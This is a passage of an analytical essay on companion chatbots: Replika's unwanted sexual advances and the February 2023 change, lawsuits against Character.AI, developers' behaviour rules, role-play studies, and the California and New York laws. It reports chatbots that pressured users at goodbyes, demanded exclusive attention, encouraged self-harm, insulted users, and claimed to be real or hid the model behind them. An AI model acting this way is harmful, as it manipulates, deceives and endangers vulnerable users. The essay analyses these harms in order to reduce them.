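Some people on Reddit guessed that "toxic users" had trained "toxicbots", and one reviewer concluded that people had turned the AI into "a big pervert". Afsaneh Razi, who helped lead the Drexel study, similarly told Drexel University that the likely cause of the behavior is companies training on user data without screening out harmful interactions.

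This could happen if the feedback consisted of votes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Replika makes 1,000 advances spread evenly over its users. The one in five users who want them upvote 30%, which gives 60 upvotes. The rest downvote only 5%, which gives 40 downvotes, because most people change the subject or delete the app instead. A model trained on the net total would learn to make more advances to everyone, although four in five users didn't want them.

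Training on user feedback would also explain why brand-new users got advances, since other people had already shaped the model. But it can't be the only cause, because complaints of harassment go back to Replika's first year, 2017, well before it used GPT-2. Even if it explains most of the advances, that doesn't make the users responsible, because they voted on replies in their own chats and the company decided to apply those votes to everyone else's.

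The direct test would be to train one copy of the model on all the feedback and another on all of it except the feedback from romantic chats, then count the advances each makes to a user who wants a friend. Luka could have run this test, but I know of no published result.

### The change of February 2023

Replika is also the best case for comparing complaints before and after a company changed its product. Namvarpour and colleagues plotted the monthly share of reviews that complained of sexual harassment and marked changes to the app.

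| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Replika starts generating replies with GPT-2 |
| June 2020 | It gains early access to GPT-3 |
| Around January 2021 | It stops using GPT-3 |
| By August 2021 | It runs its own GPT-2, fine-tuned on user feedback |
| September 2022 | Avatars can send selfies, with erotic ones from female avatars only |
| December 2022 | Male avatars can send erotic selfies too |
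| February 2023 | Luka restricts erotic role-play and other sexual features |

Complaints about Replika surged around September 2022 and peaked at 2.97% of reviews in December 2022. (The paper gives the peak as December 2023, but its data end in October 2023.) Italy's data protection agency then barred Replika from using Italians' personal data, citing risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. Replika's developer, Luka, restricted the sexual features amid hostile press coverage, and complaints fell significantly.

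The drop in complaints suggests that Luka could have prevented many of the advances earlier. It is much weaker evidence of what caused them, because a filter that blocks sexual replies would reduce complaints whether the cause was the training text, the user feedback or a prompt.

Several other things happened at about the same time. Press coverage can change who downloads an app and what they expect from it, and the fall may partly reflect fewer unwanted pictures. The share of reviews that mention harassment can also fall without any drop in the number of complaints. If 30 of 1,000 reviews in one month mention harassment, the share is 3%. If another 2,000 customers write reviews protesting the loss of erotic role-play, the same 30 complaints make up only 1%. The paper doesn't report whether this happened, but a wave of protest reviews is quite plausible.

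The change deprived users of erotic role-play, one of Replika's most popular features. According to Zhang and colleagues, it had been available only to adults who paid for it. Many of them had presumably wanted what others complained about. Namvarpour and colleagues point to earlier research on users who became distressed when a companion's behavior changed. Luka restored the feature for selected users a month later, but it didn't pick them at random, so this was not a proper experiment.

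The selfies allow a better test because they were released for female companions in September 2022 and for male ones in December. If they caused the surge, complaints about female companions should have risen in September, and complaints about male ones not until December. Many reviewers call their companion "he" or "she", so someone could check this with the existing data.

Sexual advances and clinging may also have different causes. In De Freitas and colleagues' farewell audit, published two years after the restriction, 31% of Replika's replies to goodbyes were manipulative.

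### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known lawsuit over a companion chatbot concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, in federal court. The Kentucky Attorney General's later suit, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), summarizes her allegations.

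According to that summary, Sewell had sexual conversations with characters based on *Game of Thrones*. One of them encouraged him to engage only with it. His suicidal thoughts also came up in the chats. He wrote in his journal that he and the character became depressed when they were apart. He was chatting with it shortly before he died.

A demand for exclusive attention is possessive by any ordinary definition. But to identify its cause, we would need to know who wrote the character, what the character card said, and whether the same model made such demands when playing other characters.

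Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, settled the case in January 2026, according to Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to the death or, if it did, which part of the product was at fault.

Another family sued in September 2025 over the suicide of a 13-year-old girl, Juliana Peralta. The Kentucky complaint cites a television report that between 10 and 20 Character.AI characters had started sexual conversations with her. If that many characters did this unprompted, the cause is more likely to be something they shared, such as the model, than their individual character cards. But they also shared a user, and it would take full logs to rule out her messages as a cause.

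### What Kentucky alleges

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, on January 8, 2026. (A different De Freitas led the farewell audit.) It was the first state lawsuit over chatbot harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The complaint gives Kentucky's side, and no court has ruled on the claims described below.

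The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that Character.AI used models trained on "vast, uncurated internet data sets", which created a risk of harmful or adult content. The complaint also alleges that the company fine-tuned its model on users' conversations, including children's emotional disclosures, without their consent. If that's true, Character.AI had a feedback loop like the one suspected at Replika. But the state treats this mainly as a privacy issue and doesn't claim that the fine-tuning made characters abusive.

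The complaint says that the company designed its characters to entice children "in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". It lists engagement metrics among the training data but doesn't say which ones, or whether the company rewarded longer chats. Many passages in the January version were blacked out, but Horwitz's account of the full version, which the state filed on October 7, 2026, doesn't describe an internal target either.

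The alleged warnings date from the founders' time at Google, where both worked on LaMDA, a conversational model. Google declined to release it, citing unresolved concerns about safety, ethics and moderation, and the complaint argues that the founders therefore knew the dangers. It also quotes Shazeer saying in 2023 that large companies worry about "launching products that can say anything" and that he wanted to launch as fast as possible. This is decent evidence that the founders could foresee some trouble, but it doesn't show that they were warned about jealous or threatening companions, or what caused the harm.

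Kentucky also has a legal reason to blame the model. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Kentucky argues in its complaint that the law doesn't apply because the company controls the model's training, filters and reinforcement learning, which makes the chats the company's own content. The company would presumably have a better argument for protection if user-written cards caused most of the abuse, so it has a legal reason to blame the cards.

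### The unredacted chats

The full complaint adds several chats from 2025. According to Horwitz, one chatbot called a user who felt bad about their appearance "ugly as hell" and urged them to starve themselves. Another encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. In March 2025 a user emailed the company's help center about a chatbot that had turned aggressive, wished them "good luck getting help" and told them to throw themselves off a bridge. The help center sent an automated reply promising to look into it.

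The insults matter because these chatbots attacked the user, while most of the long chats described earlier went wrong because the chatbot agreed with the user. But Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear. Some very popular Character.AI characters are openly bullies, and an insult from one of them could be explained by how the character was written. The aggressive chatbot also called the user "just a kid who have mental illness". That grammar sounds more like an online chat than a novel, which may be weak evidence about the training text, or may just echo how the user had been typing.

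If the company still has the chat logs and the old model, it could replay each chat up to the abusive message, with the original character card and with a blank one, and compare how often the insults appear.

Character.AI didn't immediately respond to Horwitz but has said before that it prioritizes users' safety. Google said it had no role in developing Character.AI's products.

Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behavior that October and couldn't. This is weak evidence that the company has fixed the problem, because Oberoi doesn't say how many messages he sent. If a character gave such a reply once in 1,000 messages, a tester who sent 100 would have a 90% chance of not seeing one.

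### Regulators and a missed comparison

Regulators have acted on companion chatbots without settling what makes them abusive. Italy's order against Replika concerned personal data and the risk to vulnerable people. Drexel University reported in 2025 that Replika's developer, Luka, faced complaints to the U.S. Federal Trade Commission. The complaints alleged that deceptive marketing led users to spend more time on the app and become dependent on it. Such complaints are requests for agency action, not findings. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen technology companies asking for stronger safeguards against sycophancy and delusional outputs.

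On the day Garcia sued, Character.AI announced changes to its models for users under 18, meant to make sensitive or suggestive content less likely. From December 2024, it also limited minors to characters its staff had reviewed. Until the company ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old could apparently talk to the same reviewed character and get replies from differently adjusted models. A regulator or court with access to the company's records could compare those replies much better than any outsider could.

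Comparing users just below and just above 18 would come close to changing the model while keeping the character card the same. Some teenagers lie about their age, which would make any difference harder to detect, and the two groups also had different safeguards. But if the same jealous boyfriend character threatened 18-year-olds far more often than 17-year-olds, the card alone couldn't explain the difference.

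## Staying in character or stopping when harm appears

A companion chatbot that has become threatening can still leave its role, ask whether the user is all right, and stop. Many users don't want characters to break role, because it spoils the scene if, for example, a vampire says he is a language model. Companies tune their characters to avoid these interruptions. Meta, for instance, tracked refusals of harmless requests as failures.

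A frightened user and a user playing a frightened character can type the same words. In a thriller, one character often responds to another's fear with more menace, so a model that continues the scene well may keep menacing a user who is really afraid. The company may also have ruled out the obvious ways of checking. xAI's prompt for Ani told the model not to ask whether users were comfortable, and Meta's Big sis Billie kept insisting that it was real to a confused man who kept asking.

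### What developers' rules require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave in ChatGPT and in products that other developers build on them. Each rule has a level of authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. They are followed by rules that only OpenAI can change, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Guidelines rank last, and context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing.

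Several rules in the October 2025 version matter for companions.

| What the model should do | Level | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Never encourage self-harm, and point to help when someone seems to be at risk | Root | Nobody |
| Avoid relationships that undermine the user's ties to other people, and don't initiate flirtation | Root | Nobody |
| Don't mislead the user | User | Developer or user, explicitly |
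| Support a user who raises mental health problems, and don't change the subject or quit | User | Developer or user, explicitly |
| Answer a goodbye with a goodbye | User | Developer or user, explicitly |
| Avoid reminders that it is an AI | Guideline | Developer or user, even by implication |

OpenAI's written rules would bar a developer from running a persona like Ani on its models, because Ani's prompt instructs the model to initiate sexual talk. A jealous character that an adult has asked for is a harder case. OpenAI wants its models to go along with role-play, and it is debatable whether fictional jealousy undermines real friendships.

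The honesty rule is weaker. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has told a chatbot called Fred to hide that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, Fred claims not to be sure, and OpenAI counts this as correct behavior.

OpenAI's self-harm rule covers hints as well as plain statements that a life may be at risk. If a user says they have lost their job, can't pay the rent and want to know where to buy rope, the model should respond to the danger instead of naming a shop. The rule may not cover a user who is afraid of a fictional boyfriend, because that fear doesn't clearly indicate a risk to life.

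OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow these rules. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), it later updated the rules on August 18, 2026, clarifying the principles on relationships with teenagers.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies less on ranked rules. It names some things Claude should never do, but mostly describes considerations for Claude to weigh when deciding how to act. Anthropic uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority on Claude's intended character.

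One of its firmer rules, as quoted by thezvi in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, applies directly to companions. It forbids Claude to deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, even while playing another AI persona. A developer could therefore give Claude a new name and personality, but couldn't have it deny being an AI to such a user, as Billie did. The model still has to judge whether the user is sincere, because people also commonly say "are you even human?" in a lovers' quarrel.

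Neither document binds a companion company that uses its own models or another developer's. The companion rules described earlier range from requiring a chatbot to be open about being an AI to letting it claim to be a person.

### How well safety-trained models play villains

If safety training makes a model worse at playing cruel characters, companies have a commercial reason to weaken it. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested 18 models and model settings on characters from existing fiction. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the characters into four moral levels:

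- paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*
- flawed but good people
- egoists, who put their own interests first
- villains, such as the sadistic young king Joffrey Baratheon

The test used 200 characters from each level. Each model received a character's profile and a scene, along with an instruction to perform as an expert actor. A language model then listed every inconsistency with the character's traits and gave it a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

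$$S=5-0.5D-0.1D_m+0.15T$$

where $D$ is the sum of the severities, $D_m$ is the highest single severity, and $T$ is the number of turns the character spoke.

Paragons scored 3.21 on average, flawed but good characters 3.14, egoists 2.71 and villains 2.62. The largest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists, and a possessive boyfriend probably belongs near that boundary. The drop is modest, though. The formula subtracts 0.5 or 0.6 points for even the mildest inconsistency, so the whole gap between paragons and villains equals about one extra mild inconsistency per character.

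Yi and colleagues attribute models' weaker portrayal of villains to safety training, and some of their results support this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score for flawed but good characters (3.37) but scored only 2.56 for villains, a drop of 0.81 compared with an average of 0.52. Negative traits such as cruelty also drew larger penalties on average (3.41) than neutral traits (3.23) or positive ones (3.16).

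Other results fit the safety-training explanation less well. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3, not Claude models, had the two lowest villain scores. Penalties were 3.42 to 3.74 for loyal characters, depending on their moral level, but only 3.33 for cruel villains. It's hard to see why safety training would make a model bad at loyalty. The study didn't measure how much safety training each model had or test the base models, so its results don't rule out that villains are simply harder to write.

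The models often failed by replacing manipulation with plain aggression. In one scene, a scheming fairy queen tries to get into a rival ruler's tower. GLM-4.6, which had the best villain score, wrote a tense battle of wits. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which the ruler shoves the queen and threatens to send her back in pieces. If safety training caused this, it made the characters cruder but no kinder. A companion chatbot with the same fault might play a quietly possessive boyfriend as one who shouts.

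### Noticing a frightened user

The villain scores don't show whether a model would stop playing a villain when a user is frightened, because the conversations were between fictional characters. A model that paused the role to check on a user would presumably lose points for inconsistency, so a company that tuned a companion on such a score would be training it to stay in character when a user is frightened.

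Models can be made safer without getting much worse at role-play, since the SaRFT method restored many refusals with almost no loss in role-play scores. But refusing a dangerous request is easier than recognizing fear, because the danger is usually clear from the request itself.

In the persona-grounded evaluation, Replika almost never set a boundary with simulated users. But those users were mostly talking about their own lives, so the test didn't require Replika to tell whether a plea was scripted or real.

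A suitable experiment would put the same frightened line into pairs of role-plays. In the first version, the user writes in the third person throughout and adds that her character backs toward the window. In the second, she stops narrating and mentions that she is alone in her flat and her hands are shaking. The experimenter would count how often the model breaks character in each version.

The model should stay in character for the first user and break character for the second, so a model that always does the same thing fails one of them. Running the pairs with and without an instruction never to break character would show how much that instruction worsens the results. Running the same test on a company's general assistant and its companion would show whether tuning for role-play had made the model worse at detecting harm.

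### "You're scaring me"

Suppose a user tells Evan, the invented possessive boyfriend from earlier, that she is going out to dinner. He stands in front of the door and asks for her phone. She writes, "you're scaring me." The chatbot has at least four ways to respond.

The chatbot can stay in character, with Evan holding out his hand and telling her that she has no reason to be scared if she has nothing to hide. That gives a dark story to a user who wanted one, but a user who is really frightened has just told the chatbot so and received another threat.

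The chatbot can stay in character and soften the scene, so that Evan steps aside, apologizes and tells her to enjoy her dinner. This keeps the story going and removes the immediate threat. But a user who wanted a menacing scene loses it without explanation, and a frightened user may find the apology confusing. In abusive relationships, tenderness after an outburst often persuades people to stay.

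The chatbot can step out of character and ask, "I'm pausing the story for a moment. Are you all right, or is that your character talking? We can carry on, change it or stop." The interruption is awkward for someone who was enjoying the scene, but they can clear it up in one message.

The chatbot can also end the scene and decline to continue. This stops Evan, but it also ends the story for a user who was fine with it and may make a frightened user feel that she did something wrong.

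The best choice depends on the probability $p$ that she is really frightened. If $C_{\text{play}}$ is the cost of a response when she is playing and $C_{\text{fear}}$ the cost when she is frightened, its expected cost is

$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{play}}+p\,C_{\text{fear}}$$

The table uses invented costs, and higher numbers are worse.

| Response | Cost if playing | Cost if frightened | Expected cost, p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 20% |
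|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 100 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Soften | 1 | 40 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| Step out to ask | 4 | 5 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| End the scene | 15 | 20 | 15.1 | 15.3 | 16.0 |

With these penalties, carrying on is best when $p$ is below about 1.6%, softening is best up to about 7.9%, and asking is best above that. Ending the scene is never the best first response, because asking has a lower penalty and still lets the user end it. Once she has asked to stop, ending the scene becomes the right response.

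Someone who rated the harm of frightening a real person far above 100 would ask sooner, as would someone who could make the question less jarring. If the harm of asking a player were 2 instead of 4, asking would become the best choice at about a 2.8% chance that the user isn't playing. A well-worded check-in could therefore do as much good as a more accurate guess about the user.

If she says it was her character talking, $p$ falls sharply, and Evan shouldn't ask again at the next frightened line. If she gives no clear answer, softening the scene is a sensible precaution.

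### Objections to interrupting

Frequent check-ins would spoil a lot of fiction that people chose freely. In a horror story, "you're scaring me" may mean that the story is working. Even a good detector would mostly interrupt people who are fine. Suppose 1% of users who write such a line are really frightened, and the detector flags 90% of them along with 10% of the others. Out of 10,000 users, it would flag 90 who are frightened and 990 who are not, so eleven of every twelve interruptions would reach someone who was enjoying the story. By the comparison above, asking would still be worthwhile, but only just. Users might also learn to dismiss the question without reading it.

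Content settings agreed before the first message would avoid many of these interruptions. The app could ask the user how jealous Evan may get, whether he may threaten or insult her, and whether she wants check-ins. It could also offer a stop word that never appears in ordinary dialogue. A user who chose a frightening story would then see far fewer questions. If she chose mild jealousy instead, the scene with Evan at the door wouldn't happen.

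Ordinary software outside the model should handle the stop word, because a model far into a role-play scene might treat the word as dialogue, and safeguards can weaken in long chats.

Settings have limits too. Someone who chose a dark story on Monday may be in a much worse state on Thursday, and a teenager can claim to be an adult. A company could also use the settings to dismiss complaints. So when a user has chosen dark content, the chatbot should require stronger signs of harm before interrupting, but it should still be able to interrupt.

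Interruptions can also patronize adults, who can read a violent novel without the publisher checking on them. OpenAI advises against reminding users that they're talking to an AI, partly because they may find it condescending. But unlike a novel, a chatbot addresses one person and can become more threatening when she objects. Asking her what she wants also shows more respect for her judgment than quietly softening the story. It would be much more patronizing to lecture her on healthy relationships or remind her that Evan is software, which she almost certainly knows.

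A user in distress can feel rejected when a chatbot breaks character. A lonely user who has finally admitted to being afraid may see a standard warning replace the companion they were talking to. Many Replika users were distressed when their companions changed abruptly in 2023.

OpenAI recognizes this danger in its rules on mental health. It gives three examples of bad replies to a user who mentions suicide. In one, the chatbot says it isn't a therapist and refers the user to a hotline. In another, it tells the user to be positive, and in the third, it expresses discomfort and changes the subject. In the reply OpenAI prefers, the chatbot acknowledges how painful the situation is before giving crisis numbers.

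A companion can follow the same order when it leaves a role. It can drop Evan's threats but keep a warm tone, say plainly that the user did nothing wrong, and stay in the conversation. This won't remove all the hurt, especially for someone who cares about Evan, but staying in character would leave the user alone with a character who is frightening them.

### What California and New York require

Two American states require companion chatbots to interrupt conversations in certain circumstances. New York's law, S. 3008, took effect on November 5, 2025. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, it requires a protocol for identifying suicidal thoughts. At the start of every interaction and every three hours after that, users must also see a notice that the companion isn't human.

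California's SB 243 also requires companies to have a protocol on suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must publish the details on their websites. According to ETO AGORA's online copy of the law, *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, a company that knows a user is a minor must also tell them that they are talking to an AI, and remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

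For adults, SB 243 requires a notice that the companion is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. An earlier draft was closer to New York's law. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the draft required a notice at the start of any conversation and every three hours, without limiting this to minors.

From July 1, 2027, California will also require companies to send its Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that includes how many crisis referrals they made, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the reports may not contain users' personal information. The referral count will show how often the software reacted, but nobody can tell how many users it missed without also knowing how many needed help.

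Evan's scene wouldn't trigger any of the crisis rules, because "you're scaring me" doesn't mention suicide or self-harm. A timed reminder is also unlikely to arrive at a useful moment, because the first one appears after three hours. In the farewell audit by De Freitas and colleagues, companions tried to restrain users who had sent only five messages, and the two-hour Bing sessions of 2023 would have ended before any reminder appeared.

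A reminder may still help someone who has mistaken a chatbot for a person. The AI warning in Thongbue Wongbandue's chat with Billie soon scrolled off the screen, and a notice repeated every three hours would at least have been visible for longer. Users who know that their companion is software, and love or fear it anyway, would learn nothing new from the notice.

Companies could measure the effect of reminders by randomly varying their timing and wording. OpenAI says ChatGPT already shows break reminders in long sessions. A test on a companion app could measure how many users take a break, how they feel the next day, and whether they still believe a character that claims to be human. If a company added the notices in New York's law only for users in that state, researchers with access to its records could also compare New York users with those in neighboring states before and after November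 2025.
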